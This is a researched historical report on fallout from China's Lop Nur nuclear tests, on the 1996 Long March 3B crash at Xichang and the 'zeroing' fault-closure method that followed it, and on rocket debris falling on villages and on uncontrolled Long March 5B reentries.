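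The estimated 194,000 deaths from acute radiation sickness would have been around 2 percent of Xinjiang's population at the time. This sickness usually kills within weeks and takes a dose of several gray, the unit of absorbed radiation. Deaths on this scale would imply very high doses nearby, but the doses scientists have since measured downrange are far smaller. Official silence is weak evidence against the estimate, because the government concealed the Banqiao death toll for thirty years.

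### Teeth, milk and monitoring stations

Tooth enamel keeps a record of radiation, because radiation creates stable radicals in it that a laboratory can count decades later. Zhumadilov, Ivannikov and colleagues, in *Data of ESR dosimetry study of population in the vicinity of Semipalatinsk*, used this method on 30 teeth that dentists had removed for medical reasons in three Kazakh settlements, Makanchi, Urdzhar and Taskesken. The settlements lie near the Chinese border, about 1,000 kilometers from Lop Nur. To find the dose from nuclear tests, they subtracted what the tooth would have absorbed anyway:

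excess dose = measured dose − (age of enamel × 0.8 milligray a year)

For example, 50-year-old enamel that had absorbed 100 milligray would have received 40 from natural background and 60 in excess. That excess equals about 75 years of background radiation. The average excess in the three settlements was between about 43 and 64 milligray, and the highest excess was 123. In a control village the average was slightly below zero, as expected with no excess and some measurement error.

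The researchers call their sample of thirty teeth insufficient, and most of the measured doses are close to the method's detection limit. The measurements also cannot show which country's bomb irradiated a tooth, and the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk was only about 400 kilometers away. The teeth are still useful for checking calculated doses. Official Kazakh estimates of the outdoor dose at Makanchi add up to 567 milligray for three Chinese tests, over four times the highest dose in any tooth there. People spend time indoors and move house, which explains some of the gap.

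Surprisingly, the Kazakh estimates show that the tower test of 1966, which should have been the dirtiest, contributed only about 6 milligray at Makanchi, while the hydrogen bombs of June 1967 and June 1973 contributed 220 and 341. A 2024 conference abstract by Harbron, Lipikhina and colleagues, *Evidence of radioactive contamination of the Abai Region, Kazakhstan*, independently supports these estimates. The team, which includes researchers at the World Health Organization's cancer agency, reviewed samples of soil, plants and milk that scientists took in the weeks after Chinese tests, and found the worst contamination after the same two explosions.

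Some of the substances in these samples, such as iodine-131, lose half their radioactivity in about eight days, so they could not have been left over from old tests. All Soviet testing at Semipalatinsk was underground in those years. The abstract is therefore strong evidence that Chinese fallout reached Kazakh villages and got into the milk. It gives no radiation doses, which the team is still reconstructing from teeth and bricks. It also makes Zhang's burst heights less reassuring, because a high explosion greatly reduces the fallout near the site but some of the debris still comes down somewhere.

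China's health ministry set up 45 monitoring stations in the early 1960s. Makhijani and Ruff summarize the measurements that scientists presented at a workshop in Beijing in 1996. In cities 400 to 800 kilometers downwind of Lop Nur, the outdoor dose averaged 0.18 milligray. Adults in Lanzhou, farther east, received about 2.5 milligray to the thyroid, which absorbs iodine, and infants received about ten times as much. The national average was about 0.14 milligray.

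These doses are hundreds of times lower than those in the Kazakh teeth, but the two sets of measurements cover people in different directions from the site, and neither comes from the villages nearest to it. Rural people received more radiation than city dwellers, and the Chinese scientists acknowledged that potentially the most exposed groups in northern China and Inner Mongolia "had not been investigated". Herders lived outdoors, drank melted snow and gave their children a lot of milk.

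Takada's estimate of the death toll is very probably much too high. Nobody can yet replace it with a better one, because there are no public measurements of the people who matter most for the calculation.

### The veterans of Gansu

Between 2005 and 2014, health officials in Gansu, the province east of Xinjiang, examined 3,721 veterans who had served 10 to 30 kilometers from the test explosions. In *Studies on carcinogenic effect on the veterans*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) found 25 malignant tumors, or 672 per 100,000 people. They compared this with ordinary cancer rates, including a national rate of about 265 per 100,000, and concluded that the veterans had markedly more cancer and that their cancer rate rose with length of service.

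The data support neither conclusion. The national rate counts new cases in a single year, while the 25 tumors were found over ten years of examinations. Spread evenly over the decade, they would amount to about 67 per 100,000 a year, well below the national rate. That figure is no better a guide to risk, because the examinations missed veterans who had already died of cancer. Men with four years of service had no cancers, those with five years had eleven, and those with eight or more had two.

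The paper mentions in passing that some of the veterans had received doses of 100 to 150 millisieverts, at least five times the average yearly limit that international guidelines now recommend for nuclear workers, so a state health agency has dose estimates for at least some of the soldiers.

### Warnings, access and payments

*China quietly rebuilds secretive base for nuclear tests*, in The San Juan Daily Star, reports that Chinese accounts describe the site as having had no permanent residents. If so, there was nobody to evacuate from it, but millions lived in the wider region. Evidence about warnings in the surrounding area is thin and comes mostly from individual memories. One resident quoted by Nuclear Risks remembered orders to stay inside with the windows shut for days and to avoid fruit and vegetables for months. After a while, the resident said, officials "didn't bother with that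 any more", although the tests continued. Enver Tohti, a Uyghur doctor who was at elementary school in Xinjiang in the summer of 1973, remembers dust falling from a still sky for three days and his teacher telling the class that there was a storm on Saturn.

Tohti later thought he was seeing too many cancers among his patients. He told Scientific American that superiors warned doctors not to research the subject. After leaving for Turkey in 1998, he smuggled a British documentary crew back into Xinjiang, where they found medical records showing cancer rates 30 to 35 percent above the national average. A proper study would have to adjust for differences in age, smoking and diagnosis, which might account for some of the excess.

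In 1990 the government showed Lop Nur to Danny Stillman, the head of technical intelligence at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory. He saw the shafts, the instruments and videotapes of earlier tests. Reed thinks Stillman's hosts may have wanted to deter the United States but most likely wanted scientific respect. Unlike Stillman, Takada was refused entry when he wanted to study the population.

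In 1989 a senior military officer acknowledged that "a few deaths have occurred" but said there had been no large disasters. In 2008 the state news agency reported that the government was paying subsidies of an undisclosed size to military personnel involved in the tests. Makhijani and Ruff cite a press report that also mentions civilians who took part. People who lived downwind do not seem to qualify for the subsidies.

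Information about the bombs has become public much faster than information about the fallout. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw the program, published his memoirs in 1984, and the official nuclear history followed in 1987. Former staff began publishing their recollections in the 1990s. Zhang drew on these sources for his November 2025 book, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, which the Arms Control Association's *September 2026 Books of Note* (2026) describes as revising the standard accounts. The book's burst heights are the most important recent disclosure about fallout, and they came from a researcher in the United States using open sources. They also support the Chinese government's case. Zhao remarks that if outsiders have exaggerated the fallout, Beijing can blame only its own secrecy.

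### Nevada and Semipalatinsk

Other nuclear powers, including democracies, also hid exposures. In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission assured people living downwind of its Nevada test site that they were in no danger. Utah ranchers whose sheep had died by the thousands sued and lost. In 1982 the federal judge who had heard their case ruled that the government had deceived his court, but an appeals court overturned him. Journalists, lawsuits and congressional hearings forced the government to release records in the late 1970s, and in 1990 Congress voted to compensate people who had lived downwind or worked on the tests. A 1997 National Cancer Institute study estimated the average thyroid dose to Americans from the Nevada tests at about 20 milligray, more than a hundred times the average that Chinese scientists have reported for China's population.

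Soviet doctors secretly studied villagers near Semipalatinsk from a clinic that supposedly treated brucellosis, a livestock disease. Zhumadilov and colleagues found an average excess radiation dose of 153 milligray in residents of the village of Dolon whose tooth enamel had formed before the first Soviet test in 1949. Public protest became possible in the late 1980s, and a mass movement in Kazakhstan helped close the test site in 1991, a few months before the Soviet Union collapsed.

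In both countries, people outside the weapons program gained the power to demand its records. Kazakhstan turned the secret clinic into a research institute, and its archives supplied the estimates of Chinese fallout at Makanchi. Residents of Xinjiang have had no comparable court, legislature or protest movement to turn to.

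## The 1996 Long March 3B crash and the quality reform that followed

In the 1990s China's rocket industry, which had grown out of its missile program, sold launches to foreign companies. When a rocket failed, these customers and their insurers could demand an explanation, which people living downwind of the nuclear tests at Lop Nur could never do. On February 15, 1996, the new Long March 3B rocket crashed next to the gate of its launch center with an American-built satellite on board, killing six people by the official count. The industry responded by enforcing a method called zeroing (*guiling*), which keeps a fault open until engineers have located it, explained it, reproduced it, fixed it and checked for it elsewhere. From October 1996, Long March rockets flew for almost fifteen years without an outright failure.

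### A launch at half price

No political deadline for this flight is on record. Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, signed the launch contract in April 1992 with China Great Wall Industry Corporation, the state company that sold Chinese launches. Smithsonian magazine's *Disaster at Xichang* gives the price as $56 million, about half that of a European launch. The Cox Report, the 1999 findings of a US House committee, listed "politics" alongside the low price among Intelsat's reasons for choosing China. The launch took place four days before Chinese New Year, but there is no sign that leaders had asked for it by then. An American engineer at the site believed that the Chinese had delayed liftoff by nine minutes because three o'clock was a luckier time.

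The commercial pressure is easier to document. Great Wall had ten satellites booked for 1996 and 1997, as Flight International reported at the time, and had already lost two since 1990. To save time, the designers built the 3B largely from existing rockets, according to China in Space's *Intelsat-708*. They took its boosters from the Long March 2E and used an improved version of the Long March 3A's third stage. The 3B's first flight carried a paying customer's satellite.

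They had also had a recent warning. In January 1995 a Long March 2E exploded soon after leaving the same launch center, Xichang, in the mountains of Sichuan province, killing six people on the ground. Hughes, the American company that had built the satellite, blamed the fairing, the shell that protects a satellite during the climb. Great Wall blamed vibration at the joint between the satellite and the rocket in high winter winds. The two companies never agreed. *Clumsy Distortion of the Facts* (1999), a Chinese rebuttal of the Cox Report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, stresses that nobody reinforced the fairing afterward. The Cox committee's technical afterword, *Technical Aspects of Technology Transfer During the Loral Failure Investigation*, blames the fairing for both the 1995 loss and an earlier one in 1992. If that is right, the 1995 rocket flew with the same weakness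 as the 1992 one because the industry had never settled what that weakness was.

### Twenty-two seconds

The Long March 3B steers by an inertial platform, a small table that gyroscopes and motors hold at a fixed angle while the rocket turns around it. If the platform tilts, the flight computer registers the tilt as an error in the rocket's course and steers to correct it. About two seconds after liftoff, at 3:01 a.m., the platform gave a false reading. The rocket tipped over before clearing the tower and flew down the valley almost parallel to the ground. After about 22 seconds it hit a hillside about 1,850 meters from the pad and exploded with the force of 20 to 55 tons of TNT.

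Chinese rockets carry destruct charges, but this one did not destroy itself. Chen Lan, who writes about the Chinese space program, explains why in *Mist around the CZ-3B disaster*, a two-part article in The Space Review. The destruct system was disabled for the first 15 seconds of a launch from Xichang so that an exploding rocket would not wreck the launch site, but the hotel, the staff housing and a village lay further down the valley. If the onboard system detected a fault, it waited another 15 seconds to let controllers choose a safer place for the rocket to fall. Controllers therefore had about seven seconds to act before the crash.

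Evacuation was the main protection for people near Xichang, but it was loosely enforced. Villagers had been leaving their homes for launches since 1984. For night launches, the launch center showed films on school playgrounds and gave the children sweets. Some people, mostly elderly, always refused to go.

The center was not strict with its own staff either. Visiting Chinese engineers lived in the Coordination Building, about 200 meters from where the rocket came down. Yu Menglun, an expert on rocket trajectories, later told state television that he and a colleague had planned to watch from the hostel roof. A call from the launch pad took Yu away, and his colleague died. Loral, the American company that had built the satellite, was stricter because it had heard from contractors about the fatal 1995 explosion. Its managers ordered everyone out of the foreigners' hotel, including young local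 staff who begged to stay and sleep. The blast destroyed practically every door, window and piece of furniture in the hotel.

### Counting the dead

State television had broadcast the launch live, and Loral employees in California had watched by video link, so nobody could conceal the crash. But the state news agency, Xinhua, published a short notice that day that mentioned no casualties. Great Wall then confirmed four dead and 52 injured. By March 2 officials had reported more than 80 damaged houses and raised the toll to six dead and 57 injured, and the official toll has not changed since.

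On March 23 an Israeli television channel broadcast a smuggled video, shot from a moving vehicle, of flattened houses and apartment blocks without walls. Western estimates of the death toll soon ranged from a few dozen to 500. On his way to the launch, the American safety specialist Bruce Campbell had seen "many dozens, if not hundreds, of people" in their best clothes outside the center's gate, and the rocket came down beside it. Officials then kept the Americans away from the debris for about 12 hours, and some of them thought the delay was to allow time to remove bodies. Campbell slipped out by bicycle and saw hundreds of soldiers but no bodies. Smithsonian magazine, which told his story, concluded that hundreds of villagers could have died.

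Chen all but rules out a death toll of 500, though not all his arguments are equally good. He argues that Mayelin, the largest village nearby, had at most about 1,000 residents in 1996 and could not have lost 500 of them and then grown to 1,600 by 2010. But Mayelin grew by a third between 2007 and 2010 alone, which must mean that people were moving in, so its later size is weak evidence of how many people died in 1996. Chen also puts the village about a kilometer from the impact, but elsewhere he describes it as just outside the gate, and he estimates that the rocket fell within about 100 meters of the gate. A blast equivalent to 55 tons of TNT can wreck ordinary houses at 200 or 300 meters but does little more than break windows at a kilometer, so the flattened houses in the video must have been close to the impact.

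Chen's other evidence is stronger. Only a few engineers were still in the Coordination Building, and most of them survived, though badly hurt. A guard whose post was reportedly about 30 meters from the explosion also survived. Within hours, the base's vice-commander gave a first count of either "seven" or "several" dead, two words that sound alike in Chinese. In the 17 years after the crash, none of the many villagers, soldiers and engineers who had been there posted an account of mass deaths on the Chinese internet. If four people lived in each of the 80 damaged houses, there were about 320 residents, so hundreds of deaths would mean that nearly everyone had stayed at home and died. The true toll was probably six or somewhat more. The main reason for doubt is the crowd that Campbell saw, but Chen answers that officials had hours to move it.

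Two of the dead were engineers from the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, the state institute that designed the rocket. The academy's Party head publicly named them in 2012 as Qian Zhiying and Yang Linzhen. He Zhuming, the rocket's deputy chief designer, had heard that two or three villagers also died. According to rumors on the Chinese internet, they were a widow, her son and a farmer, who had all refused to leave home. Officials do not seem to have named any of the villagers.

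The authorities later moved one village, Bayi, to a site eight kilometers from the pad. From 1998 they asked everyone within 2.5 kilometers to leave before a launch and people up to six kilometers away to gather in open spaces. The 1996 crash site would have been within the 2.5-kilometer zone. These rules cover failures near the pad but not the spent stages that fall far downrange after successful launches.

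### The wrong wire

By the end of February, Chinese engineers had traced the crash to the inertial platform, which sat inside four nested frames, each with its own motor. They suspected a broken wire to the inner frame's motor and tested the idea by connecting real hardware to a computer that simulated the flight. When they cut the current to that motor, the simulation matched the rocket's recorded data for about six seconds. But it did not reproduce the three times the real platform had swung back and forth during the 22-second flight. To explain those swings, the engineers suggested that the ends of the broken wire had touched and parted three times.

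Insurers had paid out almost $500 million on earlier Chinese launch failures. The next commercial satellite, Apstar-1A, was due to launch around April 1. Great Wall argued that the crash did not matter for this launch because Apstar-1A would fly on an older rocket, the Long March 3, with a different platform. On March 14 the insurers' representatives replied that they would cover the launch only after a final report on the cause and a review by an independent team. Flight International had already written that the industry would not tolerate another inconclusive explanation.

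Great Wall asked Wah Lim, a senior vice president at Loral, to lead the review. His committee included experts from Loral, Hughes and Daimler-Benz Aerospace, as well as retired engineers from other Western companies and from Intelsat. It met Chinese engineers in California in late April and in Beijing on April 30 and May 1. The members accepted the broken wire as the most probable cause, but they did not believe it had touched and parted three times, and they wanted a simulation that reproduced the whole flight. They also noticed that the recorded angle of another frame, the follow-up frame, was a flat line. The Chinese engineers said they had set the scale of that measurement badly. In its report of May 10, the committee asked them to look at the frame again.

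The Chinese team ran more simulations between May 20 and June 20. No pattern of intermittent contact in the inner frame's circuit reproduced the flight. Cutting the current to the follow-up frame's motor reproduced all 22 seconds, including the swings. Engineers then opened other units from the same production batch and found a deteriorated gold-aluminum joint in the motor's power amplifier. Great Wall announced the result in September.

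The two governments disagreed about who had solved the problem. According to the Chinese rebuttal, engineers decided on April 9 to simulate a fault in the follow-up frame and began writing the test plan on April 16, before the review committee's first meeting. According to the Cox committee, Great Wall had rejected this explanation at the Beijing meetings, and the documents it showed Loral in October dated the start of the tests to May 20, ten days after the reviewers' report arrived. Both accounts are partisan, but the October documents deserve more weight because Great Wall wrote them before the quarrel became public. Still, the reviewers did not find the bad joint, and one of their suggestions, that the frame had jammed, was wrong. An American interagency team judged in 1998 that the review may have helped China find the cause sooner, which seems about right.

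According to the committee's technical afterword, without the reviewers, pressure to proceed with the next launch could have led the industry to accept the wrong diagnosis and fly the same fault again. The insurers had the power to stop the next launch, and they used it to get a better investigation.

None of the Americans had an export license for this work. A Defense Department analyst learned of it from a trade magazine in May, and the government told the companies to stop. The Central Intelligence Agency judged that the work raised no concern about the spread of missile technology, but the Defense Department's export control office found a "serious export control violation". In 1999 the United States moved satellites onto its export control list for weapons, and in 2002 Loral agreed to pay $20 million without admitting fault. American satellites and components could no longer fly on Chinese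 rockets, and China largely left the commercial launch market. Foreign insurers left along with the customers, so any later improvement in quality had to come from inside the Chinese system.

### Zeroing

Zeroing is older than the crash. A case study published by Shanghai's Putuo district government traces it to a 1990 workshop in Shanghai, where the aerospace ministry studied the quality methods of the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. It first meant closing out three kinds of factory paperwork: tool orders (TO), fabrication orders (FO) and assembly orders (AO). The English abbreviations all end in a letter that looks like a zero. The launch vehicle academy tried the method on the assembly of a Long March 3 stage in 1991 and on a fault in the Long March 2E in 1992. The results were supposedly excellent, but another 2E exploded in January 1995.

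In 1995 the space industry's parent corporation issued its first general rules on zeroing, the process of closing faults. It set five technical criteria for closing a fault in 1996 and added five for management in 1997. The crash therefore came in the middle of the reform and gave managers a reason to enforce rules they were already writing.

The investigators of the 3B did not publish their work under these ten headings, but the crash shows what each one requires.

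| Criterion | What it requires | The Long March 3B's platform |
|---|---|---|
| **Technical** | | |
| Locate the fault | Find the exact part or step that went wrong | The amplifier for the follow-up frame's motor |
| Explain the mechanism | Find the root cause and how it led to the failure | A gold-aluminum joint decayed, the motor lost current and the platform tilted |
| Reproduce the problem | Make it happen again in a test | Cutting the current reproduced all 22 seconds |
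| Prove the fix | Correct the fault and show that the correction works | Engineers scrapped the remaining amplifiers from the batch and doubled the wiring on moving parts |
| Check elsewhere | Tell other teams and correct products with the same design | The Long March 3A has the same guidance system, so the fix had to cover it |
| **Management** | | |
| Clarify the process | Find the weakness in management that let the fault through | Factory tests missed the joint, and foreign reviewers saw staff handling flight parts carelessly |
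| Assign responsibility | Name the units and people at fault, and their shares | No public account names anyone |
| Carry out the measures | Put corrective and preventive steps into practice | The academy listed 44 corrective actions by April 1997 |
| Deal with it seriously | Hold people to account for repeated and human-caused faults | Managers planned pay incentives for quality; any punishments remain private |
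| Improve the rules | Write the lessons into standards and instructions | The corporation issued new rules in 1997 |

The requirements to explain and reproduce a fault matter most, because they prevent engineers from settling for a plausible explanation. The broken wire was one such explanation, and it matched six seconds of data. The requirements also prevent a team from closing a fault just by replacing the part. He Zhuming recalled that the designers had known before the launch about "special issues" in the 3B's platform. They replaced it, and the replacement passed its tests. Nobody has shown that the first platform had the same defect as the one that flew, but under the 1996 criteria the team would have had to find out. The method suits rockets because engineers can cut a circuit on a test bench as often as they like. Failures in AI systems may not be as easy to repeat.

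Two other sets of rules date from the late 1990s. The "72 articles" cover the management of research and production, and the "28 articles" cover the quality of particular rockets and spacecraft. Unlike zeroing, which begins with a fault, both apply before anything has gone wrong.

Reviewers inside the space industry decide whether a fault is closed. China proposed zeroing as an international standard in 2012, and the International Organization for Standardization published its version, *Space systems — Closed loop problem solving management*, in 2015, after experts from Germany, Japan, Russia, the United States and other countries had commented on it. Under the standard, the organization that had the problem also reviews whether its corrections are appropriate and effective. It must review its problems at set points, including before a rocket leaves for the launch site and again before launch.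 This gives engineers a formal reason to delay a launch, and Zhou's account of campaigns suggests that inspectors often lack one. But the reviewers are not the independent regulator that the IAEA panel had in mind, because they answer to the same leaders who want the launch.

The ISO version also omits the Chinese criterion about accountability, and its last step is to recognize the team's work and disband the team. The Chinese criterion limits punishment to faults that recur or that people cause, but people cause many faults, and the IAEA panel warned that punishing errors teaches staff to hide them. The technical criteria, however, encourage disclosure, since a team can't close a fault it has not explained. Outsiders cannot tell which pressure is stronger inside a Chinese factory.

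Zeroing has since become routine across the defense industry. *General Method for Fault Return-to-Zero of Equipment System* (Fan, Zhang and Xu, 2024) describes its use in tactical missiles and adds a sixth step, in which engineers turn each fault into design guidelines. One aim is to eliminate repetitive, simple, low-level faults. Such faults were still a concern after almost thirty years, which suggests that the method is hard to follow in practice.

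### Fifteen years without a failure

The Chinese rebuttal counts six failures in 57 Long March launches between 1970 and May 1999, a success rate of 89.5 percent. The last of the six came in August 1996, when a Long March 3 left a Chinese satellite in a useless orbit. The family then flew about a hundred times before its next outright failure, in August 2011. If each launch had still had an 89.5 percent chance of success, the chance of a hundred successes in a row would have been

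0.895^100 ≈ 0.000015

or about one in 65,000. A stricter count would end the run in 2009, when a 3B put an Indonesian satellite into too low an orbit. That leaves about 75 successes, which would have had a chance of about one in 4,000. The rockets had clearly become more reliable.

It is harder to say why reliability improved, but part of the reason is that designs mature. The Long March 2C flew 20 times between 1975 and 1998 without a failure, mostly before the zeroing criteria existed. The losses of the 1990s involved newer and larger rockets, which would probably have improved with experience in any case. Early failures returned when China introduced a new generation of rockets. The Long March 5, the country's most powerful, failed on its second flight in July 2017, and the Long March 7A failed on its first in March 2020. Zeroing corrects faults that have already appeared, so it offers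 less protection on a first flight.

The crewed space program also raised standards. Pollpeter's *Organization as Innovation* (2011) describes an industry that began the program in 1992 with an aging workforce, poor work habits and too little commitment to quality. The academies that built the rocket and the capsule had to supervise their second- and third-tier suppliers directly. Pollpeter considers the most important factor to be political support from the top and the money it brought. *Meticulous quality management in aerospace project* (2011), written by staff of the state space corporation, likewise credits large national projects with driving the corporation's quality methods.

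This program, unlike the Intelsat launch, had a political timetable. Leaders wanted its first uncrewed flight by 1999, the fiftieth anniversary of the People's Republic, and Shenzhou 1 flew that November. To make the date, engineers converted a capsule built for ground tests. Pollpeter notes that the rocket had no test launches before Shenzhou 1 and only four uncrewed flights before it carried an astronaut in 2003. The Americans had tested their Saturn V moon rocket, in whole or in part, sixteen times before putting a crew on it. China did not finish its list of component specifications until 2005, two years after the first crewed flight. The deadline brought money and management attention but limited testing. No one died in the program, which is good evidence that its engineers were capable but weaker evidence that its safety margins were adequate.

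These causes overlapped in time, and a single history can't separate them. The best sign that zeroing had its own effect would be that solved faults did not recur. The 3B's guidance platform meets this test, since the rocket's partial failures in 2009 and 2017 and its loss of a satellite in 2020 all began in the third stage. But the third stage has kept failing in different ways, which suggests that it is a weak component that checking one fault at a time has not fixed. Another 3B failed in January 2026. Simple faults have also persisted. In December 2013, debris in an engine pipe caused a Long March 4B to lose a joint Chinese-Brazilian satellite, according to Connectivity Business News' *China concludes Long March failure review* (2014).

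Even so, fewer than 2 percent of the more than 500 Long March launches since mid-1999 have failed outright, compared with over 10 percent in the period the rebuttal covers.

### What the Long March 5 delayed

A better test of safety culture is what managers do when a fault threatens something that leaders want. Emerald's *China's space programme will rebound from setbacks* (2017) called the July 2017 loss of the Long March 5 the third and most serious Long March failure in a year. No other Chinese rocket could launch Chang'e-5, which was due to bring back Moon rocks that November, or the core of a planned space station.

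Engineers traced the failure to a turbopump in one of the main engines. They redesigned it, then had further trouble on the test stand. The rocket did not fly again until December 27, 2019, almost thirty months after the accident, and Chang'e-5 flew three years late. The country celebrated the seventieth anniversary of the People's Republic during those years, but nobody seems to have rushed the Long March 5 into flight for the occasion. In July 2020 the rocket sent China's first probe to Mars. The engineers were under deadline pressure for that launch because the planets align for the trip only about every 26 months, not because the Party had set a date.

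Disclosure has improved less than reliability. The academy explained the Long March 5 failure in some detail. But before the Long March 7A's failed first flight, state media published only vague reports, and the main source of news was enthusiasts who posted photographs online, according to The China Project's *The quiet, public failure of China's new Long March rocket*.

### A cracked window and a runaway stage

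The crewed program faced a smaller test in 2025. On November 5, the day three astronauts were due to leave China's space station, the China Manned Space Agency postponed their return because it suspected that a tiny piece of space debris had hit their capsule, Shenzhou-20. Inspectors found small cracks in a window. The agency judged the capsule unfit to carry people, and on November 14 the crew came home in Shenzhou-21, which had just delivered their replacements.

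This left the new crew without a safe way home, so the agency launched an empty capsule, Shenzhou-22, on November 25. It could do so within three weeks because it keeps a spare rocket and capsule ready for emergencies, which is expensive but easy for the whole-nation system to fund. The agency accepted public embarrassment and eleven days without a safe return capsule for the new crew rather than land astronauts in a capsule with a damaged window. It put safety ahead of schedule, but the sacrifice was fairly small, because the astronauts had a well-supplied station to wait in and no anniversary or Party meeting depended on their landing date.

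Private rocket companies, which China has allowed since 2014, did not start with the state industry's habits. On June 30, 2024, the first stage of a rocket from one such company, Space Pioneer, broke free during a ground test in Gongyi, Henan. It climbed, fell back and exploded on a hillside within sight of villagers. Lingua Sinica's *Catastrophic failure* (2024) compared the accident with the 1996 crash and cited Chinese media reports of no casualties. Unlike in 1996, the first pictures came from nearby residents, who filmed the accident on their phones.

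The government has since tried to bring these companies closer to the state's standards. In 2025 the China National Space Administration told commercial space projects to tighten quality control and accept more supervision, and in November it published a plan for the sector's safe development through 2027. The companies face commercial pressure much like Great Wall's in 1996, with investors to satisfy and large satellite networks waiting to be launched. They have few foreign customers, so they have no foreign insurers who could refuse to cover the next launch until someone has explained the last failure.

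## Rocket stages that fall on villages and uncontrolled reentries

Zeroing deals with rockets that fail, but successful Chinese launches have also dropped hardware on people's homes. At 3 p.m. on June 22, 2024, a Long March 2C left Xichang carrying a Chinese-French astronomy satellite. The rocket's state contractor, the China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), declared the launch a "complete success". The spent first stage came down at Xianqiao, a village in Guizhou province roughly 500 kilometers away. *Suspected Chinese rocket debris seen falling over village after launch, video shows* (Saudi Gazette, 2024), a CNN report, traces videos of the fall to the village and describes a trail of orange smoke, running children, a loud explosion and a pungent smell.

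### Inland pads and toxic fuel

A rocket sheds its first stage a few minutes after liftoff, and the empty stage falls hundreds of kilometers downrange. NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) usually launch from the coast, so their stages fall into the sea. China built its first three launch sites deep inland during the Cold War to make them harder for the United States and the Soviet Union to attack. Rockets usually fly east to gain speed from the Earth's rotation, so those launched from Xichang, one of the three sites, usually fly over the towns and farms of southern China.

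The older Long March rockets burn unsymmetrical dimethylhydrazine (UDMH) with nitrogen tetroxide. The two liquids ignite on contact and can be stored at ordinary temperatures, which suited the missiles from which these rockets were developed, since a missile must stand ready for months. Both liquids are also very poisonous, and a fallen stage usually still holds some of each. Reddish-brown smoke suggests nitrogen tetroxide and yellowish smoke suggests UDMH, according to SpaceNews. Western space agencies have largely stopped using this combination for civilian launches, though Russia still uses it.

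Planners know roughly how fast and in which direction a stage will be moving when it separates, so they can mark out a drop zone before launch. The civil aviation authority warns pilots to avoid it, and local officials warn the residents. Before the June 2024 launch, a notice announced a "rocket debris recovery mission" in Xinba, a town near Xianqiao. Officials asked people to leave their homes an hour before liftoff, spread out in the open and watch the sky, and warned of toxic gas and explosions. Standing outdoors protects people from a collapsing roof and lets them run, but it doesn't protect them from the gas. Officials also forbade anyone to photograph the debris or share videos of it. The notice later disappeared from the internet, as did some of the videos.

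Compensation is much harder to trace, and CNN's account of the notice mentions none. The 1972 Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage its space objects cause on the ground, but it excludes that state's own nationals. If a Chinese rocket stage crushes a Chinese farmer's roof, compensation depends on Chinese law and local officials.

Rocket debris has also fallen on populated areas other than Xianqiao. In 2002 fragments from a satellite launch injured a boy in Shaanxi province. In November 2019 a booster from a Xichang launch flattened a building in southern China, according to MIT Technology Review's *A falling rocket booster just completely flattened a building in China* (2019), and fuel evaporated from the wreckage. Nobody was hurt. In December 2023 debris damaged two houses in Hunan province.

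These four cases include only one reported injury, which suggests that evacuation works fairly well, but the evidence is limited because local officials run the evacuations, report the casualties and forbid filming. The injury count also leaves out any illness from fuel in soil or water, which might take years to appear.

### The core that reached orbit

The Long March 5B, which China designed to launch its space station modules, created a different hazard. Most rockets drop their first stage well short of orbital speed, and a smaller upper stage finishes the climb. On its first four flights, the 5B reached orbit using only a large core stage and four side boosters. In the 2021 launch, SpaceNews reported, the core released its payload after 492 seconds of flight. By then the core was also in orbit and had no way to steer itself down.

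The design probably made the payload safer, since the rocket had no upper-stage engine that could fail to start, but it increased the danger to people under the orbit. Drag from the upper atmosphere pulls an abandoned stage down over several days, and nobody can predict exactly when it will fall. An object in low orbit covers almost eight kilometers a second, so a three-minute error in the predicted time shifts the expected landing point by about 1,400 kilometers.

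| Launch | Payload | Core came down | Where | Known effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 5, 2020 | Prototype crew capsule | May 11, 2020 | Atlantic, off West Africa | Debris damaged buildings in Ivory Coast |
| April 29, 2021 | Tianhe, the station's core module | May 9, 2021 | Indian Ocean, near the Maldives | No reported damage |
| July 24, 2022 | Wentian module | July 31, 2022 | Over Southeast Asia | Large pieces on land and in the sea, no reported damage |
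| October 31, 2022 | Mengtian module | November 4, 2022 | South-central Pacific | Spain and France closed airspace |

Estimates of the core's mass range from about 20 to 23 metric tons, though ESA's space debris office told DW in 2021 that the actual mass was unknown. According to SpaceNews (2022), the only heavier objects to have come down uncontrolled were the American space station Skylab in 1979, at about 77 tons, and the Soviet station Salyut 7 in 1991, at about 40 tons.

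Debris from the July 2022 core had between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 230 chance of harming someone, according to Ted Muelhaupt, a consultant for the Aerospace Corporation, an American nonprofit that tracks reentries. Space.com reported his estimate in *A 25-ton Chinese rocket booster will crash to Earth today*. The United States, France and ESA use a limit of 1 in 10,000, so the estimated risk was 10 to 43 times the limit. If all four cores carried the same odds, the chance that at least one would hurt somebody was between 0.4 and 1.7 percent.

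To see how unusual that was, one needs to know the risk from an ordinary rocket. Byers, Wright and colleagues (2022), in *Unnecessary risks created by uncontrolled rocket reentries*, calculated it with a standard formula:

expected casualties = *A* × Σ (*w* × *ρ*)

Here *A* is the total area in which falling pieces could hit a person, *w* is the share of time the object spends over each band of latitude, and *ρ* is the population density there. More than 1,500 rocket bodies came down between 1992 and 2022, over 70 percent of them uncontrolled. For the uncontrolled ones, the sum was about 0.015 per square meter. If *A* is 10 square meters for each rocket body, that gives 0.15 expected casualties, or a 14 percent chance of at least one over the thirty years. Divided among roughly 1,050 rocket bodies, the risk is about 1 in 7,000 each. The average uncontrolled rocket body therefore exceeded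 the 1-in-10,000 limit, and the Long March 5B core was about 7 to 30 times more dangerous than that average.

### Forty minutes over Spain

The fourth core hurt nobody, but it disrupted air traffic on the other side of the world from where it landed. Its predicted path crossed southern Europe, and on November 3, 2022, the European Union's aviation safety agency suggested that governments consider closing the airspace for 70 to 120 kilometers on each side of that path. Rappler (2022) reported that Spain stopped all flights over Catalonia and other regions from 9:38 to 10:18 the next morning. France also closed some of its airspace.

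Early reports counted about 300 delayed flights. *Airspace closures due to reentering space objects* (Wright, Boley and Byers, 2025) gives a fuller count of 645 aircraft, delayed by an average of 29 minutes, or more than 300 hours in total. Some planes already in the air had to turn back. Portugal, Italy and Greece, which were under the same path, kept their airspace open and had to handle the diverted traffic.

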